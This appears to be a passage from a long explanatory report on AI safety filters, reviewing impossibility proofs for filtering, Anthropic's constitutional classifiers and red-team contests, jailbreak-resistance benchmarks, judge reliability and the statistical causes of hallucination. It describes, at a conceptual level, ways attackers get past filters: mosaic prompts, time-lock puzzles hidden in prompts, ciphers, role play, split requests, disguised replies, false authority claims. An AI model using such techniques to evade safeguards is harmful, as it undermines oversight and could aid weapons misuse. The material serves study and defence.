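The third argument, and the hardest to answer, is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, but ordinary backup software also encrypts files, so a request for the encryption code alone can look harmless. A filter that judges each conversation separately never receives all the pieces together. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. Even a system that can give only two replies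 could reveal a forbidden text if the model followed instructions to use one reply for 0 and the other for 1. A text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 requests.

Mosaic prompts only help a user who knows how the pieces fit together. The more of the plan the user must already have, the less the model adds. In the extreme case, a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet does not reveal every secret that someone could spell with them. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk has to be judged case by case. They recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, which includes monitoring users and limiting what untrusted text can reach. Monitoring an account across conversations would let a filter compare the pieces, but a user could still spread them over several accounts.

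### Filters weaker than the model

Filters usually have to be cheap and fast, so developers run them on far less computing power than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turn that difference into a proof about filters that screen prompts:

1. The filter has much less computing time than the model and no access to the model's weights.
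2. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that a sender can create quickly, but that nobody else can open without a long series of steps, even with many computers working in parallel.
3. Harmless prompts vary enough for an attacker to hide such a puzzle in one.
4. The model finds any hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the message inside.

Therefore, the filter can't distinguish these harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it has to pass both or block both.

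The best-known puzzle uses repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two secret primes, say 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77. To open the message, the recipient starts from a given number, such as 2, and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The result is 16. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2^10, but the sender knows the primes and can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a vast number of squarings, the sender's shortcut is still quick, and nobody knows a comparable one for the recipient.

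The attacker can hide the puzzle because language models make random choices as they write. When two next words are equally likely, a coin flip could decide between them, and anyone who knew the probabilities could work out from the chosen word how the coin landed. The attacker replaces the coin flips with the digits of the locked message, which look random. The resulting prompt looks like any other harmless prompt, but a model that can reconstruct the choices can recover the digits.

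Premise 1 is realistic. Premise 2 is unproven, but cryptographers have good reasons to believe it. Premise 4 is the weak point, because Ball and colleagues built their model to look for hidden puzzles and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that some models defeat every weaker filter, which leaves open whether any model on the market does. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when its summary says that filtered systems "can never be completely safe".

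In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the use of a constructed model. They argue that an outside body may have to filter a model it can't inspect, so its filter should work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This is a good argument against a regulator who plans to rely on filters alone, but it is weaker against a developer who built both the model and the filter and can check whether the model solves hidden puzzles. The paper also reports small experiments in which encoding a jailbreak usually made it more likely to get past two small open filters. Ordinary models can therefore do a crude version of what premise 4 requires, though the ciphers were far easier to break than a time-lock puzzle.

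Ball and colleagues have a second theorem, about filters that screen outputs, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It concerns harm that is hard to recognise, and their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. The proof constructs a model and a measure of harm that takes far more time to compute than either the model or the filter has. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the output. The theorem therefore has little bearing on plainly written weapon instructions, since a filter can read anything a user can read and follow, and more on advice whose consequences nobody can foresee.

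Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe if they have access only to its inputs and outputs, and so intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Their proofs don't cover a filter that reads the model's activations. Such a filter could wait until the model had unlocked a hidden message and then check the contents, without having to solve the puzzle itself. The published version also suggests that government auditors should have access to models' internals, such as their weights.

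### Systems that escape the proofs

In June 2026, NIST announced a more sweeping result by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. He argued that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, adapting the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of what a finite set of axioms can prove. A system whose only guardrail is "refuse everything" is an easy counterexample to the literal claim, because no prompt will get a forbidden answer out of it.

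The other proofs also exclude that system, either explicitly or through their assumptions. It has no bad source, so Wolf and colleagues' α is zero. Su and colleagues assume that a model doesn't give every request the same reply, and Ball and colleagues require a filter to let harmless prompts through. Developers can also rule out jailbreaks completely in a less extreme system. If a bank's assistant accepts only fifty approved questions and returns only fifty approved answers, its developer can read them all. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a design like this and note that it turns the model into a large lookup table. The proofs cast doubt on whether developers can rule out jailbreaks while letting users ask anything in any words, and most people use language models for that freedom.

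There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so researchers have to search selectively. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) points out that such a search can prove that a jailbreak exists by finding one, but can't prove that there are none.

Even if an attack exists, finding it may be impractical. An attacker could in theory decrypt a message by guessing its 128-bit key, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. None of the impossibility proofs shows that jailbreaks for a well-defended commercial model must be easy to find. Vassilev's proof doesn't give a method for finding attacks, and his practical goal is to make the search require more resources than attackers have.

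Language models are unlikely to be as secure as encryption, though. An attacker can improve on a prompt that makes a forbidden answer slightly more probable, whereas a wrong guess at an encryption key gives no clue to the right one. "How well filters around the model hold" gives figures for how much effort this search takes in practice.

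## How well filters around the model hold

The impossibility proofs don't establish how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, and developers can increase that work by adding filters. An attacker then needs a prompt that gets past both the model and the filter. A filter performs one narrow task, whereas a model trained to refuse has to be helpful and cautious in the same reply.

### Screening the prompt and the reply

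*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer first writes a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an example from Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

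A language model without refusal training then writes many prompts and replies of both kinds. The researchers make more examples by translating and rewording these, disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks, and having another model invent new attacks. The filter therefore trains on forbidden content in many formats, which addresses the mismatched generalisation that weakens refusal training.

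Two classifiers, each a retrained language model, learn from these examples. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. It learns to block forbidden requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded reply could look harmless to a filter that reads only the reply.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end, but a single false alarm permanently cuts off a harmless answer. During training, the researchers gradually switched from penalising errors in each estimate separately to penalising errors in the highest estimate so far, which decides whether the reply stops.

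### What the first tests found

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described its architecture to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to all ten of the researchers' questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but no technique in them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

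One report at first seemed to succeed, but only because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai.

An updated version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%.

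Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence on a sample of prompts from the first contest. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. An input filter lowered it to 2%, and both filters together lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so even an unrestricted model often didn't answer the original question.

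In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The most successful approaches included ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous terms with harmless words.

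The challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than real use would be. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the filters. But a real attacker would have more than a week, and could share a working jailbreak with others.

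### Reading the reply together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the 2025 design. Attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text and having the model reassemble them. They could also get past the output classifier, which didn't see the prompt, by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. The researchers tested two that split up the request and disguised the reply, though a reader could decode the reply without the prompt. On graduate-level science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce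 accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. One of the impossibility arguments has the premise that the filter screens only the output, and that premise no longer holds here. But filtering took about 50% more compute, because a larger classifier now had to check every reply.

They made up for the extra computation in two steps. First, they put a lighter classifier in front of the compute-heavy one, and it passed on only about 10% of traffic. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because an alarm led to a second check, not a refusal. Next, they replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for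 a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe had to score each reply as it appeared, but its training labels covered whole conversations. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating them harmless. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's estimate of harm was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a high score on one word couldn't stop a reply by itself.

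In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Combining their two scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because probes and classifiers make different mistakes.

The researchers paid people to attack each design, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 filters. They counted a serious break when one attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half an unguarded model's detail:

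| Design | Computing cost of the filters (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute, but the fortyfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues highlight is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the comparison. The final system's refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system and 0.073% for the rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

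The gain in security is less certain, because serious breaks were rare. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions on the rebuilt 2025 design, one on the exchange classifier and none on the final system, but they made far fewer attempts on the final system. If the final system were no stronger than the 2025 design, chance alone would still produce a result at least this good about 15% of the time. The figures do suggest that the cheaper final system was not noticeably weaker. It withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak.

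### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that attackers typically find ways around defences that used to work. Testing a defence on a fixed set of old attacks can therefore show that it is weak, but not that it is strong. The 2025 filters stopped over 95% of 10,000 prepared jailbreaks, including some the researchers had designed to get around filters. When the public attacked filters of this kind and could adjust after each failure, someone found a universal jailbreak within a week.

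A fair test gives attackers a description of the defence, time to study it, feedback on their attempts and a reason to try hard. Even then, the result applies only to those attackers. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert attackers outside the programme found one using automated tools and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, substantial effort. A developer who reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak should also say who looked, for how long and with what tools.

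### How resistant current systems are

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, measured how well defences held by how long experts took to break them. He reported in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had jailbroken every leading system it tested, though the time needed varied widely. For some models, it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers concentrate their defences on the most serious risks. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

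More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured resistance in dollars. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. In July 2026, they tested the attacks on four leading models with 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

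| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a lower limit. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so a longer search might have found a successful attack. The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, for example, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of random attacks.

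Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to a model's answers because they cost too much to run at this scale, though the paper notes that such attacks can work especially well against the strongest systems. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show only that these models resist common, ready-made attacks. The comparison is more informative about the weaker models, because it shows that some developers had left out defences that competitors were already using.

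Two months earlier, three of the same researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every forbidden request they made in plain words, but each of three simple attacks worked on 98% to 100% of requests in every area tested. One, a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes to prepare. The other two were a false claim of special authority, which took 45 minutes, and a reply that the attacker had already begun, which took 150 minutes.

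The model's perfect score on plain requests therefore did not indicate how it would do under attack. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone running such a copy can also leave out any filters.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its November 2026 results for several new models, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest the same month, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

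If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.4% would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 tries, though the chance usually grows more slowly. The same rate could come from one reusable weakness in the model or from occasional, unrelated failures, and a reusable weakness is far more useful to an attacker with a long list of questions.

In December 2026, the evaluation company Arena tested how often 15 open models complied with dangerous requests without being jailbroken. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from real conversations and gave them to the models, which could use software tools in a sealed environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

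Each model received each request five times, and on average it complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. If every run had had the same 15% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 56%, so the models must have complied repeatedly with some requests and refused others every time. Models complied in 26.9% of the runs they started by using a tool, but in only 2.1% of the runs they started by responding in words.

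The broader Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 1 December 2026). A model that refused everything would not get the top score. The index draws on four public tests and one new test of common jailbreak techniques. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more resistance to jailbreaks, since a model could also gain points by answering more harmless questions. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without filters, so part of any gap between the two groups may come from the filters rather than the models.

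These results can't be put on one scale because the testers used different questions, definitions of success and measures: an expert's hours, the price of an automated search, the success rate of a single attempt, or the response to plain requests. They consistently show that resistance varies widely between developers. They also suggest that the best defended systems of 2026 take much more effort to break than most systems did a year or two earlier, at least on the few subjects that developers guard most closely.

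### Why success rates mislead

Two attack success rates may not be comparable, partly because the tests may allow different numbers of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One repeatedly rewrote the request and the other wrapped it in layers of fiction. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the fiction attack, when it could use up to 25 replies per request and the fiction attack got only one. When both had at most five, the fiction attack reached 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack ran, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal. Plotting success rate against the number of attempts would let readers compare attacks at any limit.

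The choice of judge can affect measured success rates even more. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. The simplest was keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By this measure, translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight attacks. When a language model checked whether the replies were specific and convincing, the same attack's success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. In 31 of 50 selected replies, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

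No judge was always the strictest. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the fiction attack a success rate of 0%, while the language model judge gave it 37.3%.

Repeated attempts make a lenient judge's errors worse, because one mistaken verdict among many replies is enough to record a success. The researchers sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times without any jailbreak. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, while the language model judge found one for half of them. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Keyword matching had accepted some incoherent replies that happened to include words from the request.

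*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automatic judges with human verdicts on two collections of replies. The harder collection has 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini didn't refuse, but people marked only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test, was right 64.7% of the time when it labeled a reply a success.

Mu's figures imply that this judge counted 85 replies as successes, although 30 of them (more than a third) were failures, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel, so the reported success rate is 26%, close to the true 22%. How much they cancel depends on the mix of replies. On a well-defended model, the judge would have few real successes to miss, and false alarms could make up most of the reported rate.

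The two most accurate judges in Mu's comparison broke the decision into parts, for example by first checking for a refusal and then rating how specific the reply was. Another precaution is to count only the replies that two judges both flag, as Biroli did when repeating the analysis of two models.

Automatic judges can also make a model look safer than it is. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human labels on 600 attempts. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks, but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those about biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every biological attack, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the team did find ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. But the team's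 counts of universal biological jailbreaks are probably too low, including the zero it reported for Grok 4.5.

Few of these judges can tell whether a forbidden answer is correct. Sharma and colleagues graded replies by how many key details they shared with an unguarded model's replies, and found that some attackers had scored well by getting long replies full of loosely related technical material. Timm and colleagues' labellers were not weapons specialists. They judged whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, so detailed instructions with a wrong quantity could still count as a success.

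## Why training produces confident false statements

Models also give false answers when nobody is trying to jailbreak them. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

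Training text contains plenty of mistakes, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. They also argue that post-training could remove many more of these errors, but doesn't because the most influential tests reward guessing.

### Using a text predictor to judge truth

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It starts with a list of every plausible statement on some subject, such as people's birthdays. Some are true (the set *V*) and the rest are false (the set *E*). A tester makes a true-or-false quiz from the list. Half the quiz is true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model trained on. The other half is false statements, each equally likely to be picked.

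A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. The tester takes the model's verdict to be "true" if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements, and "false" otherwise. Theorem 1 links the model's mistakes on the quiz to the mistakes it makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

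- err is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of quiz statements that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones.
- δ is a mismatch between the model and its training text. It compares the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold with the share of the text that those statements make up.

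Suppose the subject is the birthdays of ten people whom this kind of text mentions equally often, but the model's training data includes only eight of the birthdays. Ignoring leap years, each person has 365 possible dates, so there are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones. The model gives each of the eight birthdays in its training data a probability of 10%. For each of the other two people, it spreads 10% evenly over all 365 dates because nothing in the data favors any of them. Each date gets a probability of 1 in 3,650, just below the threshold of 1 in 3,640.

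On the quiz, this model accepts the eight familiar statements and rejects all the false ones, but it also rejects the two true statements it never saw. Those two make up a fifth of the quiz's true half, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 10%. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about one of the two unfamiliar people 20% of the time and guesses the right date only once in 365 tries.

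The general proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it must give that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, but the statement appears on the quiz with probability only 1/(2|*E*|). Each mistake of this kind therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate on the quiz.

When the model rejects true statements, the argument limits how much of the probability below the threshold can belong to true statements. True statements make up half the quiz, so the share of the training text that falls below the threshold is twice the rate of wrong rejections. A model that matches its training text puts about the same total probability there, with δ allowing for any mismatch. At most |*V*| true statements fall below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for little of that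 total, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest must go to false statements.

A model trained on error-free data still makes errors because it learns how often people's birthdays come up in text and goes on stating them at that rate for people whose dates it has never seen.

The result depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold. Its average training penalty would fall if all of their probabilities were multiplied by the same factor and the others were reduced to compensate. A model at a minimum of the penalty cannot be improved this way. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration because only two totals have to match.

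A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no false statements, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text gives a date in 90% of the relevant passages and the model never does, δ is 0.9 and the lower limit on errors falls below zero. The theorem therefore implies errors only for models that still imitate their training text. Post-training can move a model away from that text, and Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

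Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text wouldn't be enough to prevent confident false statements, because people write "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's. Someone who writes an obituary, for example, usually knows the date of birth and states it. A model that imitates such text will abstain about as often as people do, but not specifically on the questions it can't answer.

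### Facts that appear only once

Developers can't list the facts missing from their training data, but they can estimate how many are missing. Alan Turing devised the method, which ecologists can also use to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If an ecologist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. This estimate comes from setting one of the 1,000 aside at random and treating it as the next catch. There is a 20% chance that it was the only one of its species, and therefore that its species is missing from the other 999.

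The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday facts from the same source will concern people whose birthdays don't appear in the data. The model can only guess at those, so a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The facts that appear once indicate how much the model never saw. They aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them.

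Theorem 3 makes this precise for facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, with 364 wrong answers each, the second term is about half a percentage point. With a billion examples the third is also about half a point, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 19% if δ is negligible. With only a million examples, the third term is almost 12 points and the guarantee drops below 8%.

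The proof of this theorem, in the paper's supplement, uses the fact that training data contains no information about the birthday of someone it never mentions. It therefore makes no mathematical difference whether that birthday was fixed decades ago or is drawn at random after training ends, and no training method can predict a draw that hasn't happened. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learner that comes close to the theorem's minimum error rate. It memorises every fact it sees, abstains on the rest as often as the text does, and otherwise guesses. Its error rate is also about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

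The 20% is an average over questions that come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so the rate would be lower for users who ask mostly about celebrities and higher for users who ask about their neighbours. The theorem gives no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times, which fits with how rarely models get the capitals of countries wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirmed the relationship between false statements, calibration and facts seen once.

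Models can also make false statements when their training data contains the facts. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, such as bibliographies and their writers' websites, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of publications. A model can also be badly suited to a task even with unlimited data. The language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next one. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time if both prompts are equally common. Modern models have a milder version of this problem when they count the letters in a word, because they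 process text as tokens instead of letters.

### Truth and breadth

A model can avoid false statements by saying very little. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that only writes "I am a language model". They ask whether a model can avoid false statements and still have breadth, which they define as the ability to produce every valid statement that wasn't in its training data.

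A learner that sees only valid statements can't always tell an invalid statement from a rare one. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. The learner receives valid numbers at random. If 7 hasn't appeared after a million draws, the learner can't tell whether it is the exception or just rare, so it must risk either producing a false statement or leaving out a valid one. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that in most interesting cases of this kind, no system that writes one token at a time can be relied on to avoid false statements while covering the full range of valid ones, however much valid data it gets.

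Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that a learner can achieve truth if nothing else is required of it. In the puzzle, the learner can do this by always naming the second-smallest number it hasn't seen. Once it has seen every number below the exception, the exception is the smallest unseen number, so its answers are correct from then on.

It could even output every unseen number except the smallest, and would eventually leave out at most one valid number at a time, so it would lose very little breadth. The theorem shows that a model can't have both perfect truthfulness and full breadth, but it doesn't measure how much a truthful model has to leave out.

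A learner can achieve both truth and breadth if it also receives invalid examples labeled as invalid, because the exception will eventually appear with its label. Pretraining text contains few such labels, but raters or programs can supply them in post-training by marking answers as wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that this feedback could be crucial for reducing hallucinations. The section "Checking answers with a second model or outside sources" covers a related theorem about detecting false answers.

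### Claims that false answers are inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to have proved that no language model can avoid hallucinating. Their argument adapts Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the right answer to question 100 is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, and so on for every question, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

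The proof is mathematically sound, but it has little to do with errors about ordinary facts such as birthdays. It defines the correct answers in terms of the models' answers so that every model gets some wrong. This shows that no model is right about every conceivable world, but not how often a model is wrong about the actual one. Infinitely many errors can also be harmless. If a model failed only on questions more than a million words long, nobody would ever see its errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar reply, arguing that enough good training data can make the probability of a false answer negligible.

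Xu and colleagues' "Hallucination is Inevitable" assumes that each question has exactly one correct output and counts every other output as a hallucination. "I don't know" is therefore an error whenever the designated answer is something else. But an abstention isn't a false answer, so a model that always abstains is a counterexample to the title's claim.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a different argument, about how a model combines pieces of its own knowledge. He pictures the parts of a network, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the auction would meet four conditions:

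1. The parts report what they know truthfully.
2. The combined answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
3. Every relevant part contributes.
4. The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz used results from auction theory to prove that no method of combining the parts can meet all four requirements when the parts compete over a fact they share. He found similar conflicts in two other settings. In one, the parts give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next, and combining their forecasts produces a sharper forecast than the parts justify.

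The current version of the paper claims less than its title suggests. The results hold only under stated conditions, and the "hallucination" they establish is excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. Karpowicz states explicitly that the results don't prove the output must be false.

In Karpowicz's own example, a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. Karpowicz objects to a plain "I don't have information about the outcome" because it leaves out what the model has learned. But the model could also say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. This answer is truthful and uses all the information the model has. His only objection to it is that users may find it more irritating than a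 decisive made-up answer, but users' preferences don't limit what a model can write.

A developer could build a model that never states a falsehood without contradicting any of these theorems, though the model might not be very useful. In practice, it is harder to build one that abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the others.

### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Most tests of language models count the share of questions answered correctly, so abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess can't score lower and may score higher. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point more on average than one that says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues proved that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

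Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from its abstentions, not from a lack of knowledge. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

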